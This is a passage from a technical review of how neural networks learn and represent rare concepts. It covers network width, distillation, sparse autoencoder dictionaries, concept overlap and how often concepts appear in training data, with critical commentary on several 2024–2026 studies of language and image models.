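The best experiment on width, in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026), uses artificial strings of 16 symbols generated from a small grammar. The grammar starts with one symbol and, at each of four levels, replaces every symbol with a pair of others, chosen from four pairs permitted for that symbol. At one chosen level, the researchers made some replacements rarer than others. When they compared widths, the four replacements had probabilities of about 48, 24, 16 and 12%.

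U-Nets with widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 were trained on 20,000 different strings out of more than six billion possible ones. The models first learned the grammar and came close to using the replacements at the right rates. Later, as they began to copy training strings, they overused the most common replacement and underused the rarer ones. This phase lasted longer in narrower models. After 4,000 passes through the data, more than 95% of the widest model's output was copied from the training set, while the narrowest model's share had barely reached 10% after 100,000 passes.

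Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network reassigns neurons from rare replacements to storing training strings, and that a wide network has enough spare neurons for both. This resembles the competition for space in the toy networks, but the researchers did not measure neurons or directions. The models could also produce the rarer replacements before copying began, and the extra demand for storage then displaced them. The model 4,096 wide has 409 million parameters and the model 1,024 wide has only 25 million, so a limit on the information in the weights would explain the result equally well.

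Stopping training when the loss on new strings starts to rise also generally prevents rare replacements from disappearing, though the two events can happen close together.

An experiment on real pictures gave a similar result. When trained on 10,000 faces, a model with 63 million parameters spent longer producing faces with common attributes than a model with 109 million did. The two models differ in depth as well as width, and the experiment measured only how often an attribute appears. Neither experiment tests whether a rare attribute looks right when a user asks for it.

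Other comparisons of size have the same weakness. The text-to-image models in *Imbalance in Balance* differed in both width and depth. They ranged from 100 million to one billion parameters, and their ability to combine concepts grew much more slowly beyond 200 million. In language models, Gu and colleagues found a much sharper effect of size. When they fixed the share of biographies in the training text, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then quickly rose above 60%. The effect isn't confined to learning facts, because they found a similar threshold when models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line from examples mixed into mathematical texts.

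### Narrower copies of a language model

Researchers can vary a language model's width through distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) used Pythia-410M, an open language model with 24 layers, each 1,024 wide, as the teacher. Their five students had the same vocabulary and number of layers as the teacher, but their widths ranged from 128 to 1,024.

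To predict what the students would lose, they trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the teacher's middle layers. It found 28,665 features that fired more than once in 100,000 tokens, with 218 of them active at a time on average. The average firing probability is therefore $p = 0.0076$. Sarkar and Deka assume that each dimension can hold

$$g = \frac{1}{p \ln(1/p)}$$

features, which comes to about 27. All the features would need a width of 1,065, which is also what Guo and colleagues' formula for the critical width gives for these numbers. A narrower student should keep the most important features and lose the rest. Importance here is a feature's average squared activation, so a feature that rarely fires tends to rank low.

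The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero if they agree exactly.

| Student's width | Parameters | Features predicted lost | Final loss, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 7,989 | 0.652 |
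| 1,024 | 405 million | 1,097 | 0.586 |

Narrower students clearly did worse, as the theory predicts, but they also had far fewer parameters, so almost any theory would predict the same ranking.

The numerical agreement adds little. Sarkar and Deka had to multiply their predicted losses by 8.97 and add 0.623 to match the observed ones. With two adjustable numbers and five points, this fit explains 99.3% of the variance. A curve they fitted to the same points, $11.6\,m^{-0.47} + 0.13$, explains 99.8% without using information about features. The two fits also give different estimates of the loss that doesn't depend on width, 0.62 nats for the first and 0.13 nats for the second.

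Sarkar and Deka attribute that part to the architecture. But the widest student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle match it exactly, so its loss of 0.586 must come mostly from incomplete training. They also found that training the narrowest student for another 10,000 steps lowered its loss by 2.8%. The final losses are therefore upper limits on the lowest loss each width can achieve.

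### Problems with the capacity formula

The formula for $g$ also breaks down when features are common. If every feature is always present, $p = 1$ and $\ln(1/p) = 0$, so $g$ becomes infinite, but Sarkar and Deka give its value as 1. However common the features are, $g$ never falls below 2.7 features per dimension. This doesn't matter at $p = 0.0076$, but some of the toy networks they used to test the formula had $p = 0.2$.

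At the other extreme, with $p = 0.01$, the formula gives 21 features per dimension. A toy network with 10 or 20 features should therefore lose none of them at any width, but one dimension has only two directions, so the features would have to share them. Sarkar and Deka report their best accuracy at this firing probability, presumably because such rare features add very little to the loss even when the network represents them badly.

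Their summary of the toy results is also confusing. The main text reports a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%, which would mean that a typical prediction is off by almost as much as the loss itself. The abstract seems to present much the same figure as a success, reporting a median accuracy above 93%. The correlation of 0.93 between predicted and actual losses shows that the formula ranks them well, but Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that it overestimates their size.

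Another discrepancy affects the paper's claim that all three measured layers give about the same critical width. For one of these layers, the paper reports about 7,400 active features in one place and 235 in another. The critical width is 1,147 using the lower figure and would be about 10,600 using the higher one.

### Broad concepts survive

If the narrowest student loses 88% of the teacher's features, it might also lose recognisable concepts. Sarkar and Deka tested six concepts by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, for each one on the activations of a middle layer, using 2,000 passages with the concept and 2,000 without it.

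| Concept | Teacher | Student 128 wide |
|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Is in French | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Contains code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Is about sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Is a legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
| Is a medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

The average absolute change in accuracy was 1.27 percentage points. Sarkar and Deka interpret the rise for code and the fall for sports as signs that the student had redistributed its capacity. Each test had only 800 passages, so the rise for code could easily be due to chance.

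They say all six concepts survived because hundreds of features support each one, so enough remain when most are gone. This is plausible, but the probes don't test it. The probes average activations over a whole passage, and a passage in French or about medicine contains dozens of words that identify it as such. A network could therefore lose every fine distinction within medicine and still pass. This would fit the networks of Prieto and colleagues, which preserved the general topic of uncommon science words but not the identity of each word.

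None of the probes tests for a rare concept, and nobody checked whether the 25,219 features the formula predicts to be lost are in fact missing from the narrowest student. This check looks feasible. Even a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would fire about 3,000 times in the 300 million tokens Sarkar and Deka used to train their autoencoder, which is enough to train a probe for it in each student. Comparing equally rare features that overlap with their neighbours to different degrees would then test the overlap explanation.

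## Inside trained models: finding rare concepts and predicting errors from overlap

Liu and colleagues could read overlaps directly from the output layers of language models. In the middle layers, researchers first have to estimate the directions, and this is hardest for rare concepts.

### Frequency and dictionary size

In an early large-scale study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. The SAEs' dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. To test whether a dictionary covered a concept, they gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five entries that responded most strongly to the last token. The model then described what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether any description specifically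 indicated the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found entries in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They looked at frequency more closely using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to cover a concept once its frequency in text exceeded a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, meaning entries that activated at least once over 10 million tokens. The three dictionaries had roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live entries, so their thresholds were slightly below one appearance per 1, 2.7 and 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to cover a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

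Templeton and colleagues suggest a connection with Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If a dictionary covers concepts in order of frequency, the rarest of its $N$ concepts has a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

The threshold changed by a factor of about 12 across dictionaries for the same model, so it doesn't reflect the model alone. Many of the concepts missing from the smallest dictionary must therefore have been in the model already. The SAEs were also trained on text much like Claude's training data, so concepts that were rare in one were usually rare in the other, and the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity on the SAE from its effect on the model.

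### A frequency threshold without an SAE

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* by counting how often facts appeared in the training data of open models. They studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a company and its headquarters. For each relation, they used eight examples to estimate a single matrix and offset that turn the model's activations for the subject into its activations for the answer. They then used this map to edit the activations. A successful edit might make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

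The share of successful edits correlated with the average number of times the subject and answer occurred together in a training sequence (correlation 0.82). The share was consistently above 0.9 for relations whose average count reached about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B.

Merullo and colleagues tested versions of OLMo that had seen between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, and relations above the threshold had high scores even in the early versions. A thousand joint appearances seemed to have about the same effect in 41 billion tokens as in 2 trillion, although the rate is almost 50 times as high in the smaller sample. This suggests that the number of exposures matters more than a fact's share of the data. In the toy networks, by contrast, whether a feature gets a direction depends on its frequency relative to other features.

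The higher threshold in the smallest model could reflect competition for space, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Requiring a simple linear map for a whole relation is also stricter than requiring a direction for one concept, because a model can correctly give one company's headquarters without using the same linear map for every company.

### Rarely drawn attributes in image generators

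Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues trained SAEs on bottleneck activations from two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL, recorded while the models generated images of occupations and everyday scenes. They searched for dictionary entries that rarely activated and whose images differed from the average image. The attributes they found included female doctors, framed portraits of doctors and trains with large plumes of smoke.

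Two other AI models voted on each picture and found the attributes in about 20% of the pictures from either generator. Human participants saw them even less often in most cases, for example in 0.7 out of 10 pictures of chief executives. In FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer-based generator, the attributes appeared in 11% of pictures of doctors, but more of the highly ranked entries were hard to interpret.

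These generators therefore have directions for some things they seldom generate. But an attribute that appears in a fifth of the pictures for a prompt is far more common than a concept that appears once in a million tokens, and the attribute may not be rare in the training data.

The method also requires the generator to draw the attribute at least occasionally. If a model draws a plain box whenever someone asks for a pay phone, an SAE trained on those activations might learn an entry for the box. (*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* also applies SAEs to generated images, but to compare them with real ones.)

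Using real photographs avoids this difficulty, though the SAE still needs enough examples. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE entries to labelled attributes in photographs of birds. Very few birds in the set have purple underparts, and none of the four pictures retrieved for that attribute showed it. The paper attributes this to a lack of training examples for the SAE. It also found that the matching scores of untrained SAEs rose steadily with dictionary size, so a larger dictionary can seem to cover more concepts just because it has more entries that could match by chance.

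### Why a dictionary can miss what a model has stored

An SAE learns rare features slowly for much the same reason an ordinary network does. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider an isolated feature that fires with probability $p$. The average update to its dictionary direction is proportional to $p$, so under plain gradient descent the remaining error shrinks as $e^{-\eta p t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the training time.

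If the frequencies of $K$ features fall with rank as $i^{-\alpha}$, the slowest direction takes at least $K^\alpha$ times as long as the fastest. For 16,384 features and $\alpha = 1$, that is a factor of 16,384. In a simplified analysis of Adam, the lower bound is still the square root of that factor, or 128.

Vafaii and colleagues correct the updates for frequency, so their model learns rare and common features equally fast if the frequencies it assumes match the real ones. They also let overlapping entries compete over several rounds before the model settles on the activations for an input. In a synthetic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, their method detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any alternative they tried.

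On Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, a dictionary with 524,000 entries trained with the new method on about 6 million tokens matched a published dictionary of the same size trained on 8 billion. The two were compared on how well a single entry can identify a concept, across 113 classification tasks. These tasks weren't chosen for rarity, so the comparison doesn't show how many more rare concepts the new dictionary contains, but it does show how much results can depend on the way an SAE is trained.

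The competition between entries helps because a standard SAE computes each activation from a single dot product, followed by a fixed function such as a ReLU. Vafaii and colleagues prove that no such calculation can give the exact probability that a feature is present when its direction partly overlaps with another's. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the triangle of directions in a plane. If the three features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, an SAE with the same three directions gives them activations of 0.3, 0 and 0. The model may still be able to use the two features the SAE misses, because a later layer may have a better readout.

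Cui and colleagues present a theorem that this SAE is the best possible one for reconstructing the activations, even if the dictionary has spare entries. There seems to be a simple counterexample. Four entries that point both ways along two perpendicular axes can reconstruct every point in the plane exactly without any of them matching a feature. A penalty on the number of active entries would discourage this solution, but good reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee the right concepts. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) also stresses that an SAE's dictionary represents whatever the reconstruction loss rewards.

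That loss barely penalizes an SAE for omitting a very rare concept. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Suppose a concept appears once in 10 million tokens and accounts for 5% of the variance on that token. It then contributes about 0.0000005% of the total variance, so an SAE could omit a great many such concepts without noticeably raising its loss.

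A dictionary can also divide concepts differently than a person would. One "San Francisco" entry in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponds to eleven more specific entries in the largest. Entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City without an entry for the city itself.

Another common failure is absorption, in which an entry for a general concept doesn't activate in cases that a more specific entry covers. An entry for birds might not activate for a kingfisher if the kingfisher entry already includes what kingfishers share with other birds. Absorption doesn't seem to be worse for rare features, at least in one small test. *C²R* (2026) examined 26 features for individual letters in Gemma-2-2B and found a slight tendency toward more absorption for common letters ($r = 0.30$, $p = 0.135$), with little for Q, J and X. However, the SAE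 had an extra penalty designed to reduce absorption, and even Q is common compared with most of the concepts discussed here.

A dictionary entry can also point in nearly the right direction and still fail to activate for its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network with known features and looked for entries whose directions matched them. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched entries never activated when their feature was present, and in a poor one, 17 of 22 never did. The network stored some of these features in the opposite direction to another feature. SAE activations can't be negative, so an entry that points along one feature doesn't activate for its opposite. The usual matching score ignores the sign, so it counts the entry as a match for both.

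Bal also compared 83 concepts with a published dictionary for GPT-2 small and found good matches for only seven. A handful of entries were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, so a concept's nearest entry may have little to do with it.

An SAE that performs well may still not have settled on particular features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the one-to-one match between features from different SAEs keeps improving substantially with more training data, while measures of SAE performance follow a different pattern. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

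If a concept can be named in advance, training a probe on labelled examples is therefore a better way to test whether it is present than searching an SAE's dictionary. SAEs are more useful for finding neighbouring concepts that nobody thought to look for.

### Predicting which combinations will fail

The most direct test of the overlap explanation so far concerns language models. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, asked whether the directions of two concepts predict a model's failure to combine them. (The International Conference on Machine Learning lists the work as *Lossy Superposition*.) They did not use SAEs. They estimated each concept's direction, or a set of directions, from the model's activations on examples of that concept, then calculated a score called compositional interference:

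$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_{i \in S}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|$$

Here $S$ is the set of directions involved and $a_i$ is one of them. For two directions, the score ranks pairs by the size of the cosine between them. Calculating the score doesn't require running the model on the combination.

They began with SCAN, an artificial language in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained small transformers on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands, keeping the total at 100,000 training examples, and tested them on new commands. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by the correlation between the score and a correct answer. The overlap explanation predicts a negative correlation.

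| Commands seen in training | 8 wide | 12 wide | 32 wide | 64 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17%, −0.07 | 70%, −0.28 | 79%, −0.18 | 79%, −0.22 |
| 8% | 47%, −0.12 | 96%, −0.16 | 96%, −0.17 | 96%, −0.18 |
| 80% | 96%, −0.08 | 99.6%, +0.05 | 99.8%, +0.03 | 99.9%, −0.04 |

The correlations were mostly negative, as predicted, except where the models made almost no errors. They were also small, with the strongest accounting for about 8% of the variance in whether an answer was correct. Longer commands contain more concepts and are presumably harder, but the trend largely persisted among commands of the same length. It was weakest for the shortest commands, where many failures were miscounts such as jumping three times for "jump twice".

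With 4% of the commands, widening the network from 8 to 12 greatly improved accuracy, but widening it from 32 to 64 changed nothing. Doubling the share of commands raised accuracy from 79% to 96% at widths 32 and 64, so the remaining errors in these wide networks came from a lack of varied examples. SCAN commands use only about a dozen different words, so a network 64 wide has ample room for a separate direction for each. Lu and colleagues found that the directions in such a network were closer together when it had seen fewer commands. This overlap seems to come more from poor learning than from a lack of space.

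### Two-step questions and facts in other languages

Lu and colleagues then tested Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model with 3 billion parameters. One test used two-step questions, such as asking for the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions where the model could answer each step separately, so it had the necessary facts. They took one direction from the activations for "author of *1984*" and the other from those for "birth year of George Orwell".

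Across 26 sets of questions, the correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.21. When the researchers grouped the questions by score, the correlation between the groups' scores and accuracies was −0.855. The second correlation is stronger because averaging within groups removes most of the variation between individual questions. The score is much better at predicting which groups of questions will be hard than which individual questions the model will get wrong.

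Activations tend to cluster by type of prompt, and Lu and colleagues' result depends on subtracting each cluster's average before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation was +0.18. They have a good argument for the subtraction, because the predicted trend also appeared within each pair of clusters, where differences between clusters can't produce it. But they identified the clusters by looking at plots, which leaves some room for choices that happen to favour the hypothesis.

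In the other test, the researchers prompted the model for facts in ten languages. They used only facts that the model got right in English, and took each fact's direction from the English version. They represented each target language by a set of directions that captured 99% of the variance in 8,000 texts. In every language, the model was more likely to fail on facts that overlapped more with these directions. The correlation between overlap and success ranged from −0.08 for Chinese to −0.29 for Dutch.

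The score's usefulness for finding errors varied just as much. Ranking Dutch facts from most to least overlap gave an average precision of 42%, compared with 22% for a random order. For Korean, it was 77%, compared with 71%.

They also tried to predict accuracy for whole topics, such as national capitals. With 20 topics per language, the correlation was statistically significant in only three of the ten languages. With one of the alternative overlap measures they tried, it was significant in eight. The general pattern is fairly convincing, but the exact measure still needs to be tested on new data.

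### Frequency and cause

None of these experiments held concept frequency constant. A fact the model knows in English may still be very rare in Korean text, and two facts a model can recall separately may differ greatly in how often they occur. If rarer facts have larger overlaps in Llama, as rarer features did in the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, differences in frequency alone could produce the correlations.

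Comparing facts within each language controls for differences between languages, but not for differences between facts. Counting joint appearances, as Merullo and colleagues did, would let researchers compare equally frequent facts, but this requires a model with public training data, such as OLMo, rather than Llama, whose training data isn't public.

The researchers didn't change overlap directly either. In SCAN, overlap varied with the share of commands seen and the width of the network, and both could affect accuracy in other ways. Each SCAN network also came from a single random seed.

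In one of Bal's toy experiments, a network had 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, 82% of the features shared dimensions when each was present in 1% of inputs, but only about 8% did when each was present in 5%. With 8,000 steps, the sharing disappeared, so it had come from slow learning rather than a shortage of dimensions.

Lu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why overlap can cause harm even when perfect recovery is possible. If the model's readouts deviate slightly from the ideal ones, the error is at most the size of the deviation times the length of the activation vector. Two features of strength 1 with overlap $c$ add up to a vector of length $\sqrt{2+2c}$, which is 1.41 for perpendicular directions and 1.90 for an overlap of 0.8, so the maximum error grows by about a third. With an overlap of −0.8, the length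 falls to 0.63 and the maximum error shrinks, although the score counts positive and negative overlaps as equally harmful. This mechanism might explain a modest correlation, but it is unlikely to explain why a concept fails nearly every time.

### Which concepts occur together

Two overlapping concepts can't disturb each other in an input that contains only one of them, apart from false activations. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore propose a measure for pairs of SAE entries that includes how the entries are used:

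$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\;\pi_{ij}\;M_{ij}$$

The dot product $d_i \cdot d_j$ is the overlap between the two dictionary directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs in which both entries are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths in those inputs. Suppose one pair of entries has an overlap of 0.5 and is active together once in 100,000 inputs, while another has an overlap of 0.05 and is active together once in 100. At equal strengths, $I$ is 100 times as large for the second pair.

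Costa and Tolooshams trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. During training, the total squared overlap in the dictionary rose, but the squared interactions fell from their peak because entries that were often active together became closer to perpendicular. An average over all angles would have suggested that interference was getting worse.

When the researchers let the SAE use different directions for reading and writing, entries that were often active together tended to overlap positively, but the reading directions mostly did not pick up these neighbours. In this setup, positive and negative interactions made up 40–50% of the size of the reconstruction. Entries can therefore be read cleanly even when their stored directions overlap heavily, much as Garg and colleagues showed in theory.

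These measurements describe how an SAE combines its own entries. Costa and Tolooshams say that a positive or negative $I$ doesn't by itself imply a benefit or harm to the reconstruction or the model's behaviour.

$I$ is also a poor measure of the risk to a rare concept, because it averages over all inputs. Suppose a concept appears once in 100,000 inputs, and a neighbour that overlaps with it by 0.5 is present in half of those appearances. At strength 1, $I$ is only 0.0000025. Dividing $I$ by the rare concept's frequency gives the average interaction over the inputs that contain it, which is 0.25 and more relevant to the risk. Costa and Tolooshams use a similar conditional average to calculate how much other entries disturb the reading of an active entry.

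### An experiment on rare concepts

A good test would start with a generator whose training data are open, so that researchers can count how often each concept appears and how often any two appear together. They could then choose equally frequent concepts that each overlap with a neighbour to a different degree but seldom appear with it in the data.

When researchers estimate concepts' directions from too few pictures, random error makes the concepts seem to overlap less than they do. Suppose that pictures scatter as much as in the earlier example of airplanes and trucks in a layer 256 wide. A true overlap of 0.5 would then look like about 0.28 with 13 pictures of each concept, and about 0.495 with 1,000. Using fewer pictures for rarer concepts would therefore make their overlap look too small. To compare concepts fairly, researchers can use the same number of real pictures for each, including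 new ones from outside the training data.

The researchers would then ask for the rare concept alone, with its overlapping neighbour, and with another object that is equally common but overlaps little. If overlap causes the errors, the neighbour should produce more of them than the other object, and the sign of the overlap should predict their form. If the effect is as large as the correlation of −0.21 in the two-step questions, about 180 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

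To establish that overlap causes the errors, researchers would also have to change the overlap. They could continue training two copies of the generator on the same data in the same order. In one copy, an added penalty would push the rare concepts' reading directions away from their neighbours' storage directions. In the other, a penalty of the same strength would act on randomly chosen pairs. If both copies improved equally, the benefit would come from the extra training or the penalty in general, not from removing the particular overlaps. The separating loss of Rodriguez and colleagues had no such control.

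## What generators produce when asked for rare concepts

Few researchers have access to both a generator's activations and its training data, so most studies of rare concepts look only at outputs, which means they can include commercial systems.

### Frequency and performance

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how many image-caption pairs in a model's training data contained each one. A pair counted only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then tested 24 image generators and 10 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. On average, performance rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency $f$:

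$$\text{performance} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore adds about the same number of points. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy at naming the concept in a picture. The three models have the same network design but different training sets.

| Training set | No pairs found | 1–10 pairs | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
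| CC-12M (12 million) | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

The differences between the rows are as large as those within them. One to ten pairs make up a share of LAION-400M more than 100 times smaller than of CC-3M, yet the LAION model correctly named concepts with that many pairs four times as often as the CC-3M model did. This suggests that relative frequency, which mattered a lot in the toy networks, matters less in CLIP than something else, perhaps the amount of training data on related things.

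Miscounting may also contribute. The LAION model was right about half the time on concepts for which the search found no pairs at all, and Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses examples. (The columns also contain different concepts in each row.)

In the two smaller datasets, accuracy dipped for some of the most frequent concepts. Many of these have names with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", or cover a wide variety of things, such as "dog".

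Individual concepts may improve abruptly even though the overall trend is smooth. Merullo and colleagues found frequency thresholds for factual relations in language models. If each visual concept had its own threshold, the average over many concepts could still rise steadily.

The evidence on image generators was weaker. The main measure was an automatic score for how attractive a picture is, which is a poor guide to whether it shows the right thing. The trend was less pronounced than for CLIP, and existing human ratings were inconsistent. Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran a small study in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated headshots of 360 public figures and six people compared them with real photographs. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of the name's frequency in captions. Since every concept was a face, differences between kinds of objects can't explain this trend.

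### Rare concepts and larger models

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including many bird species and aircraft models. Among CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, going from 151 million to 2.5 billion parameters raised accuracy on these concepts from 42% to 64%. On ImageNet, whose concepts are more common, accuracy rose from 67% to 80%.

Larger models were better overall, with no sign of a special benefit for rare concepts. The error rate fell by similar proportions on both tests, 37% for the rare concepts and 40% for ImageNet. These similar declines narrowed the gap between the tests from 25 points to 17, so the narrowing alone does not support the prediction that errors on rare concepts fall with width.

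The researchers had three image generators make pictures of 25 rare and 25 frequent concepts, then used the pictures to search a collection of real photographs. The closest photograph showed the right concept less often when the concept was rare. The gap was 13 percentage points for SDXL, 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 for Dreamlike Photoreal. However, many of the rare concepts have close lookalikes, so they would probably be harder even if they were common.

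### Later studies of frequency

Studies of newer models find the same general pattern. *GuessBench* (2025) includes a test in which GPT-4o guesses what constructions in the game Minecraft represent. GPT-4o tended to be more accurate when the answer was more common in a large text collection, with a correlation of 0.77 or 0.85 depending on how the researchers grouped the answers. Both correlations are between group averages, and the task tests recognition rather than generation.

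*Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, contain a smaller share of correct claims when their subjects are rare. TinyComma 1.8B, a much smaller model, did badly on frequent subjects too.

Researchers usually can't count how often a concept appears in the newest models' training data, because most developers don't disclose that data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests 32 language models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge, uses a public text collection as a substitute and therefore treats its findings on exposure as associations.

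A request can also be unusual because it combines common things. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) separates the two kinds of rarity with pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c_1,c_2) = \log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

If two words each appear in 1% of captions, they would appear together by chance in one caption out of 10,000. If they appear together in only one out of a million, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is −4.6, although neither word is rare. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests combinations of objects that never occur in the training data and finds that the frequencies of the individual objects still predict how well CLIP handles the combinations.

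In one experiment in *Imbalance in Balance*, the model's own prediction errors were a better guide than concept frequency to what needed more training. Giving more weight to infrequent concepts raised the success rate for combined concepts from 33% to 49%, while weighting by prediction errors raised it to 66%.

### Conceptual blindspots

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, compares real and generated pictures using a dictionary of 32,000 automatically discovered features, whereas frequency studies start from a list of concepts.

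They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B and gave each caption to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky, all from 2022 or 2023. They then passed the real and generated pictures through DINOv2, a separate vision model that doesn't generate images, and then through an SAE trained on DINOv2's activations for about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. To make the dictionary more stable, they required each of its directions to be a weighted average of real activations.

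For each dictionary entry $k$, they compared its average activation in the two sets of pictures:

$$\delta(k) = \sigma\bigl(\bar z_k^{\,\text{generated}} - \bar z_k^{\,\text{real}}\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

These thresholds depend on how the activations are scaled. Suppose a concept appears at strength 5 in 1% of the real pictures and in none of the generated ones. The difference in averages is only −0.05, so the formula alone gives a score of 0.49, even though the generator never drew the concept. The researchers also scaled activations differently in different analyses. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking concepts than for measuring how severely a generator underproduces them.

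The models suppressed concepts such as bird feeders, DVD discs and white space on documents, and exaggerated others such as wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. In all four models, the distribution of scores had a longer tail on the suppressed side.

Some failures were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky left out pans that the other three drew correctly. Across all 32,000 concepts, the scores of the two Stable Diffusion versions correlated at 0.82, but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's.

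In a follow-up test, at least two of these failures also occurred when the prompt asked for the concept. The researchers had ChatGPT write 50 prompts for each concept and generated five pictures per prompt. Kandinsky generally failed to draw a bird feeder, though it sometimes drew a holder or a string. Stable Diffusion 1.5 could draw bird feeders but failed on shiny DVD discs, which Kandinsky could draw. Both models were trained on LAION-5B or data derived from it, so rarity alone is unlikely to explain why they failed on different concepts.

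Bohacek and colleagues found larger differences for rare concepts, especially suppressed ones, but they measured frequency in the 10,000 real pictures, not in the full training data. A concept that occurs once in a million pictures would have a 1% chance of appearing in that sample, so this result concerns moderately rare concepts at most.

Generators can also fail on concepts that aren't rare. They have trouble with human hands and with objects in groups of four, according to the conference abstract of the blindspots paper. Hands are extremely common in photographs, but they usually take up few pixels, so an extra finger presumably adds little to the training loss.

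Further training can bring generated pictures closer to real ones without widening the network. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on human preferences between pictures generally matched real pictures better than the original did. But a close match doesn't always mean that a model has learned a concept well. Some of the closest matches seemed to be copies of templates from the training data, such as outlines of clothing.

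Because the dictionary comes from DINOv2, this study doesn't directly measure overlap inside the generators. Two dictionary entries could have nearly the same direction in DINOv2 but perpendicular directions in Stable Diffusion. The study also misses anything that DINOv2 or the SAE represents poorly. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues instead used SAEs on the generators' own activations.

### What happens before the image model sees the prompt

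Commercial image systems often have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. Users typically can't turn this step off, and web interfaces don't show the rewritten prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, tested how much the rewriting contributes to cultural stereotypes.

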